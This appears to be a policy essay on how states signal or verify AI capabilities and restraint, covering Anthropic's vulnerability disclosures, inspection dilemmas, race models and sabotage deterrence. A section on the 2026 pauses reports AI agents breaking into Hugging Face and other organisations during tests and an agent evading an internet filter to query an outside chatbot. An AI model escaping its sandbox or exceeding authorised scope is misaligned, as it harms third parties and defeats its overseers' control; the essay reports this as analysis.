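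Anthropic made its claims fairly believable without releasing the model's weights or describing how it was trained, mostly by disclosing software flaws it had found. Attackers could no longer use the published flaws against updated machines. This suited Anthropic, which wanted the flaws repaired, but a state that wanted to keep its exploits would have to sacrifice a few of them to do the same. In April Anthropic could describe less than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found, and that was enough to impress many specialists.

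A state could not easily produce outside testimony like Mozilla's and Cloudflare's. Both companies were believable because they had used the model themselves and had their own reputations to protect. A military that used its model only for secret work would have no such witnesses, or only ones that a rival had no reason to trust.

Withholding the model did little to reassure those without access. An American customer could reasonably feel safer because criminals could not buy access. From Beijing's point of view, the same policy gave American companies and the Pentagon a powerful hacking tool and denied it to Chinese defenders. It also left Anthropic with private knowledge of thousands of flaws in software that China uses. By November, about 88 per cent of the flaws it had reported had no known patch. Anthropic's stated policy is to tell the software's maintainers, but a Chinese official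 cannot confirm that it does not also tell American intelligence agencies.

Open-source patches protect Chinese users once they install them, but they also help attackers find the flaws on machines that nobody has updated. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws, from which it selected 40 as potentially exploitable. It then tried to exploit them and succeeded with more than half. In one case, the work took less than a day and cost under $2,000. China would therefore need to get the patches and install them quickly, and the partners had a head start on both.

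### How soon did others catch up?

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity before then, on 1 September, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, although the two companies' measures are not directly comparable.

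The closest guide to when Chinese developers might catch up is Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months on cyber tasks. With the same lag, an open Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. The real delay would be somewhat longer, because Anthropic's partners were already using the model several weeks before the announcement. Kimi K3's failure in the Chrome tests suggests that the hardest skills may also take longer to match.

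Meanwhile, Anthropic was relaxing its own restrictions. On 21 August it made Mythos 5 available in a product that scans customers' code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On 6 October it opened a programme in which qualifying security teams could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Strict withholding had lasted about as long as the lead it protected. In that time, partners repaired some important software, but by November most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known fix.

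## Can a state prove restraint?

Anthropic could publish some of the software flaws Mythos found as proof that the model had found them, but it could not prove that it had kept the rest from American intelligence. Likewise, a state can show a rival what it can do, but it can't prove that it has no weapon, because inspectors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A has hidden a banned AI cluster in one of 200 buildings. If B inspects 50 of them at random and finds nothing, its estimate falls only to 43 per cent. After 150 clean inspections it is still 20 per cent. Both figures hold only if B's list of buildings is complete and A can't move the chips between visits.

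### Iraq and South Africa

After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq declared a large stock of chemical weapons, and United Nations inspectors supervised its destruction over the next few years. But Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and its biological weapons, kept poor records, and for years denied that it had ever made biological weapons. When inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and found no stockpile. But in January 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had no convincing evidence of destroying the 8,500 litres of anthrax it admitted making. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The following year, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and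 they found only a small number of old chemical munitions.

Saddam Hussein wanted his enemies to have some doubt about his weapons, so Iraq isn't a pure case of a state trying to prove its innocence. Full records might not have prevented the war, because the American government also wanted to remove him. But even if he had tried, by 2002 he would have had trouble proving that Iraq's anthrax was gone, because there was none left to inspect.

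South Africa had an easier task when it gave up its nuclear weapons. It had built six bombs, and it dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted the programme in 1993. It still had the highly enriched uranium from the bombs and the daily operating records of the plant that had produced it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used the records to estimate how much uranium the plant could have made, and found the estimate consistent with South Africa's declaration. They also watched workers make the country's underground test shafts unusable. South Africa had already destroyed most of the bomb designs, so it proved its case without revealing how to build a bomb.

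The uranium made this possible, because no bomb could exist without it and inspectors could account for it. A trained AI model has no such ingredient. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive, so deleting one copy in front of witnesses shows very little. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the large amount of computing power, or compute, needed to train such a model.

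### Paying for a promise

A state that can't prove an absence can try to make its promises believable. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. They consider four kinds of costly signal, as does a 2023 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | CSET's example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public commitment to test AI models |
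| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on AI systems and on the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the money by behaving as promised | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET's study covers many kinds of intentions. Most of these examples would show that a state is careful with AI, but not that it won't use AI against a rival, since an aggressive government also wants models it has tested and understands.

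Patell and Guest's examples relate more directly to the promise itself. To tie its hands, the United States could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. It could also write this principle into its models' specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants a model to behave, and pay researchers to make the models follow it. The researchers' time would be partly a sunk cost and partly an installment cost. For a reducible cost, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

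An example based on Patell and Guest's model, with invented numbers, shows why these signals differ. B may launch a preventive war before A gains an overwhelming lead in AI, and the war would leave A 30 worse off. If there is no war, A would gain 100 from using its lead against B if it is aggressive, and nothing if it is restrained.

A restrained A would bear a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would bear up to 130, because it would also get the chance to gain 100. Sunk costs therefore can't prove restraint, since an aggressive state will accept any that a restrained one would. Ordinary costly signals work the other way, because a pretender is unwilling to bear the cost. Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs.

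Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. If the penalty is 40, an aggressive A will make the promise, wait for its lead, break the promise and still gain 60. If the penalty is above 100, even an aggressive A will leave B alone, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces. Reducible costs work in a similar way, except that A loses property instead of reputation.

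### Power shifts and type shifts

The penalty has to remain large after AI has changed the world, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A state strong enough to overwhelm B might also be able to take its chips back by force, though it would have to attack B and the country holding the chips at the same time.

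The type shift problem is that a government's intentions may change. If each new American administration had an 80 per cent chance of being restrained, the chance of three restrained administrations in a row would be only 51 per cent. The same leaders may also become more aggressive once they have the power to dominate. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy helps a little, because it gives the rival new evidence.

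Some signals of restraint would also reveal strength. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they warn that a rival could take this reform as a sign that new weapons were coming.

These problems are worst when B is certain that A will gain a decisive lead. Suppose B would lose 100 if it were overwhelmed and 15 if it fought a preventive war. If B is sure that A will gain the lead, A has to convince B that the chance of A using it against B is below 15 per cent. If B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a lead is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that A would gain it if so, A only has to bring B's estimate of the chance that A would use it below 60 per cent. Patell and Guest add that B may expect to catch up eventually, in which case A's promise only has to last until then.

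### Removing the option

A more ambitious approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make an attack impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. It could also build weapons that work only in defence, such as a missile that disables itself if it crosses into a rival's airspace.

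Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. Even a harmless model might help build a dangerous successor or invent a weapon that needs no AI. B would also have to believe that the systems it knows about are safe and that A has no others. If a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, that is only weak evidence that it is safe, because it may still have the ability. To believe that A has no other systems, B would probably have to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

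### When inspection exposes a state to attack

Inspection can also be dangerous for the state that allows it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later war. Iraq had reason to worry about this in the 1990s. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam.

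The trade-off can rule out an agreement that both sides want. Suppose the two states are again dividing a prize worth 1. A would save 0.10 by not arming, but B will accept a limit only if it has a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation. Suppose also that each ten-point increase in the chance of detection gives B enough information to raise its chance of winning a war by 1.5 points. The monitoring B needs would then raise its chance of winning by 10.5 points. A would lose 0.105, more than it would save, so it refuses.

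More discreet sensors could solve this problem. If they reduced the leakage to one point for every ten, A would lose only 0.07 from the monitoring and would accept it. But if B could use AI to learn twice as much from the same records, A's loss would rise to 0.14 and it would refuse again. Daley argues that better monitoring can in this sense also mean better spying.

### Declared limits on training

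Daley applies the argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and would let the other side monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A jointly governed technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Daley assumes both states want to avoid surprises, but a state that expected a large and lasting lead would have little reason to join.

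Such monitoring probably need not reveal much. A large training run is hard to hide. If each AI chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, so inspections would not give away a secret location. The chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to count. B needs to know how much computation A used but not which algorithm or data. A could publish hash commitments to its records and let B choose a few to check, and zero-knowledge methods could limit what B learns to a yes or no.

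Daley is less confident. He notes that missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI clusters between the two. One cluster may serve researchers, customers and the military. Records of its use could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work. A state that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access.

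Political leaders also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology alone. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Daley's main remedy is filterability, the ability to separate the fact that inspectors need from everything else. The technical body would have to specify what its instruments could reveal and test how much a rival could learn by repeating questions or combining the answers with other data. It would also limit how long anyone kept the data. Daley wants experts from both sides to test evasion methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, to stop opponents from inventing new technical objections each time a deal comes close.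 A similar group worked on nuclear-test monitoring for two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. He expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

The strong case seems right about total computation in a known data centre, which is the main quantity, but weaker on everything needed to show that no other data centres exist. Even perfect records would measure only computation, which is one input to a model's capabilities. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, a training run at the limit three years from now would match one that uses eight times the limit today. Some models also perform better when they run for longer on a problem, without further training. A limit on training doesn't stop a state from using the models it already has against a rival.

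### The pauses of August and September 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work because they had lost control of their AI agents. During a cyber test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests.

| Announcement | What stopped | For how long |
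|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

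*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the last pause to 20 September, when an agent in training evaded an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

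The companies didn't publish what the pauses cost them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a two-week pause gave up at most roughly 7 per cent of that lead. OpenAI lost less than this if its other research continued. Shelving a finished model probably cost OpenAI more, because it gave up sales.

Outsiders could check very little of this. They could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear in October, but not why. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports OpenAI's reason for pausing but doesn't show that training stopped. Satellite images can't show whether a busy data centre is training a model or serving customers. OpenAI kept announcing mathematical results in October, and a rival had no way to know whether OpenAI had finished that work before the pause.

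Even a rival that believed everything it was told about the pauses had little reason to see them as restraint towards itself. A developer whose agents attack the wrong targets has to fix them whether its government is peaceful or aggressive, since an unreliable model is a poor weapon. Suppose China thought there was a 90 per cent chance that a restrained United States would have let its companies pause, and an 80 per cent chance that an aggressive one would have. If China initially thought the two were equally likely, the pauses should have raised its estimate that the United States was restrained from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

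CSET argues that signals are more credible when companies and officials send compatible ones. In this case the signals conflicted. Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, while President Trump, VOA reports, opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. The pauses were weaker evidence of state restraint than of the companies' fear of losing control of their models, a fear Chinese developers might share.

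### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

By then the two governments were talking about that shared fear. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September, as part of trade negotiations. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two sides scheduled the next round for 27 November.

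| Subject | What the two sides said | What each can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | They agreed in September to set one up | Whether the other sends a warning about an incident it has already detected |
| Testing practices | The American side expected an exchange | Whether the other's methods work on models that anyone can download |
| Human control of military AI | The American side described a spoken understanding | Nothing so far |

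The channel has the firmest basis because both governments' written statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), agree on it in almost the same words. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not identify who would staff it. If one side detected a serious accident in the other's systems and had received no warning, it would learn something about the other's honesty. Otherwise, silence could mean either that no accident had happened or that the other side was hiding one.

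On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Shared methods would help each side understand the other's published results, but they wouldn't give either side access to a model the other kept secret.

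Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

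Human control would be hard to verify even with a written agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still had to decide which operations counted as major and how much human involvement was enough. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and to an outside observer, his army looks much like one that lets the software decide. Checking would require records from inside the command system, which could also help a rival plan an attack.

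Other American assurances were just talk. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but also that it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says two Chinese ministries opposed the restriction.

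The talks also involve Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who favours the talks partly because they give "visibility into where China is going". She also asked whether the United States wanted to lose its chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese negotiators who expect the Americans to think this way have good reason to reveal less about the accidents and tests that the talks are meant to cover.

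## When does revealing strength start a race instead of deterring?

A rival that learns of a state's lead in AI has to respond without knowing how the state will use that lead. The rival can concede, compete harder, or attack before the lead grows. Conceding makes sense only if the rival believes that the lead is real and that the state will keep its side of the deal after it grows even stronger. Competing makes sense if the rival expects to catch up soon enough to matter. Attacking makes sense only if the rival thinks that waiting would be worse and that an attack could stop the state's progress.

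Suppose A and B are again dividing a prize worth 1. A has proved that its AI system works and offers B 0.30, but if A later breaks the deal, B will get only 0.10. B could instead spend 0.10 on a crash programme, which would bring it 0.50 if it caught up and 0.10 if it didn't. It could also attack now, at a cost of 0.15, with a 35 per cent chance of winning the whole prize. The table shows what each response is worth to B on average.

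| What B believes | Concede | Compete | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 90% likely to keep the deal, and B is 30% likely to catch up | **0.28** | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| A is 90% likely to keep the deal, and B is 80% likely to catch up | 0.28 | **0.32** | 0.20 |
| A is 20% likely to keep the deal, and B is 30% likely to catch up | 0.14 | 0.12 | **0.20** |

A's proof is equally convincing in every row. If B expects to stay behind, whether it concedes or attacks depends on how much it trusts A's promise.

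### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

A race can also cause accidents. Patell and Guest note that governments fearing American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this recklessness among teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting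 corners.

With two teams, the equilibrium level of safety depends on what they know (it can never exceed 1):

- **No information.** Neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both choose µ/2e.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses x/(1 + e).
- **Public information.** Both capabilities are known. The leader always wins and chooses Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the teams.

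The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When µ is 2 and enmity is 1, a leader with a capability of 1.6 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If it learns its rival is at 1.5, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If it learns its rival is at only 0.4, it chooses complete safety.

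Under private information, a team takes large risks only when its own capability is low, and such a team wins only if its rival is also weak. Under public information, teams take large risks when their capabilities are close. As skill matters more (higher µ), the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when skill matters a lot, but it can be safer when skill matters less and enmity is moderate.

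Ignorance is the safest condition, but a state that has a capability to reveal already knows something about its own strength. It can only choose whether to share that knowledge.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

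where m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10.

Private information is always at least as risky as no information. Whether public information is riskier still depends on m, which measures how decisive small leads are. In the paper's main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private until m reaches about 6 and riskier beyond that. When luck decides most of the outcome, a state gains little by cutting corners, even against a close rival. As small leads become decisive, two states that learn they are close both have a strong reason to take risks. But for the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave no room for luck, put the risk at about 49 per cent whether information is private or public, so openness need not add much danger even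 in a very decisive race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. The same disclosure might therefore calm a rival early in a race but alarm it near the end. The danger also grows if the loser runs risky tests, as a state that lost an AI race probably would.

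Neither model lets a state choose what to reveal, and a state controls only the information about itself. The models also leave out deliberate attacks, so they can help explain when competition becomes reckless but not when it leads to war.

### Three Cold War revelations

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it as an example of a close race made public. In response, the Eisenhower administration turned to an army team it had earlier passed over, which put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. Later that year Congress created NASA and passed a law to pay for scientific education, and supporters of both measures cited the Soviet launch.

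Other parts of the competition began before Sputnik or years after it. The United States gave its first intercontinental missile top priority in 1955. President Kennedy proposed landing on the moon in May 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed.

Sputnik also made a later bluff more believable. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in 1961 and the United States had 40. The researchers think credible information might have prevented a dangerous build-up. Yet the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had around a thousand by the mid-1960s, so fear of being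 behind can't explain all of the build-up.

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made the American advantage public. He said the United States could strike back after a Soviet surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets had used. He hoped to discourage Khrushchev from using force over Berlin. Khrushchev had lifted his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier, so the speech did not win that concession.

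The following May, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which some historians connect with Gilpatric's speech. Khrushchev already knew how few long-range missiles he had, but he learned from the speech that Washington knew too, so he could no longer rely on bluffing. He had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and moving some to Cuba was a quick way to narrow the gap. But in his memoirs he wrote that his main reason was to defend Cuba, and that the balance of power was an additional one. American missiles in Turkey also angered him. The speech may have added to the pressure on him, but the imbalance would have troubled him even without it.

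When President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, the United States had no working missile shield, so he was revealing an ambition. The arms researcher Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents, concluded that the Soviet Union soon found ways to avoid an expensive contest over missile defence. It worked instead on better missiles and on weapons that could attack satellites.

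The plan also held up arms control. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if the programme stayed in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Reagan offered to share the technology, but the offer was not credible because, as Gorbachev replied, the United States would not even share equipment for dairies.

### AlphaGo and DeepSeek

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo's victory had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Their account is better evidence of a link than the timing alone, but it doesn't establish that AlphaGo caused the plan. China had already included AI in its industrial policy in 2015, and the American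 government had published its own AI strategy in October 2016.

Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao as evidence that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. This evidence helps explain why a board game might influence national policy, but it doesn't show who wrote the plan or why.

The American reaction to DeepSeek's R1 was similar. A week after the model's release in January 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value in one day, and President Trump called the model a wake-up call. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report in which senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. DeepSeek had released a preview two months earlier, so a rival government can miss even a public demonstration.

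R1 clearly prompted the bill that two members of Congress introduced in February to ban DeepSeek from government devices. But much of the American acceleration had other causes. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to 500 billion dollars on data centres, the day after R1's release, too soon for R1 to have caused it.

Rivals usually responded to these revelations by competing. Neither DeepMind nor DeepSeek had asked the other country for anything, so there was no concession to make, and both leads looked temporary. Chinese commentators likewise discussed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos mainly in terms of catching up and exposure to attack. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI by showing what AI can do in battle.

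### The danger of worst-case guesses

Secrecy can also start a race, because a government that can't see a rival's progress may assume the worst. American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, as saying he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. Better information might therefore have prevented the race. But they also note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become likely, so better information did not stop the race once it was under way.

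Hidden progress also makes it harder for two sides to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ruins both firms. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

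If the disaster is likely enough, the firms can develop no faster than safety research advances, each knowing that the other would respond if it raced ahead. A delay before a new capability becomes visible weakens this restraint. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a firm could develop its technology. With a six-month delay, a cheating firm can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival sees anything.

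Transparency doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm can stop for good but learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race forever. A shorter delay prevents this, but it also tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, shortening the delay slightly can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, while shortening it a lot restores that equilibrium.

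These models concern information about what a rival is doing now. They support letting a rival see whether a state is speeding up or slowing down, but they don't show that the state should also advertise its most impressive capabilities.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They argue that no major power will wait while a rival builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every government would expect this, none would try to gain dominance this way.

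Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. Spying on a project to learn how far it has progressed.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
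5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

A rival could lose much less by sabotaging a project than by going to war, so its threat to attack becomes more believable. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage the site during that time.

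The proposal depends on each state being able to see when another is getting close. AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that they can. Counts of chips and data centres miss better algorithms, as R1 showed. Progress may come too suddenly for intelligence agencies to follow. Many laboratories at different sites may contribute to it. Spying can also increase tension, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can steal its methods too.

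Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a genuine attempt at dominance. If a spy agency detects 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of ordinary projects, about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary projects, but if it waited for more evidence it might act too late.

Hendrycks and colleagues' original proposal has partial answers. They think AI companies are easy to spy on, and they advise against security strict enough to keep out a superpower, partly because it would make escalation more likely. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a project on site and report only whether it was building a destabilising model,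 though they call this speculative.

These measures would deal with false alarms better than with sudden breakthroughs. The security they require is also hard to get right. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the security must keep models away from terrorists while letting rival governments observe and sabotage each other's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI but probably not halt it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving. It also argues that the threat of attack could lead to military escalation.

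In the bargaining model, a state can win concessions by convincingly showing its strength, but under MAIM, a state that appears close to dominance risks an attack on its data centres. This gives it a reason to look weaker than it is, which undermines the visibility that deterrence depends on.

### Which response is a rival likely to choose?

Four conditions matter most. None of them settles the matter alone.

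| Condition | Favours concession | Favours competition | Favours attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Large | Small | Large, or likely to become so |
| Catching up | Slow or too expensive | Feasible | Unlikely |
| Time left | Too little for the rival to change the outcome | Enough to catch up | Just enough to stop the lead |
| Reassurance | Credible | Too weak to make falling behind acceptable | Missing or unbelievable |

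A large lead can discourage a rival from racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, finds that a weaker state holds back from using a dangerous technology until it catches up, if it has little capability or is only moderately hostile to the leader. But a large lead also gives a hostile rival more reason to attack, so a state that proves it has one also needs to reassure its rival.

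How easily a rival can catch up depends partly on how much computing power the capability requires. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) lists this requirement among the main technical uncertainties because it affects both racing and pre-emption. A demonstration may persuade a rival to look for the algorithm if that is all it needs, but a rival that would need several years of chip production may see no realistic way to compete.

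The leading state can also make conceding more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. Each side can have a reason to keep the pact even if no court enforces it. Unlike Reagan's offer, the pact can give the weaker state something from the start.

Rivals now match published AI models within months, so they would probably respond to an ordinary demonstration by competing. Evidence that AI had taken over AI research could instead provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of development into a year. A rival that believed this was happening would see the lead growing, with little hope of catching up and very little time to act. Without credible reassurance, it would have its strongest reason to attack.
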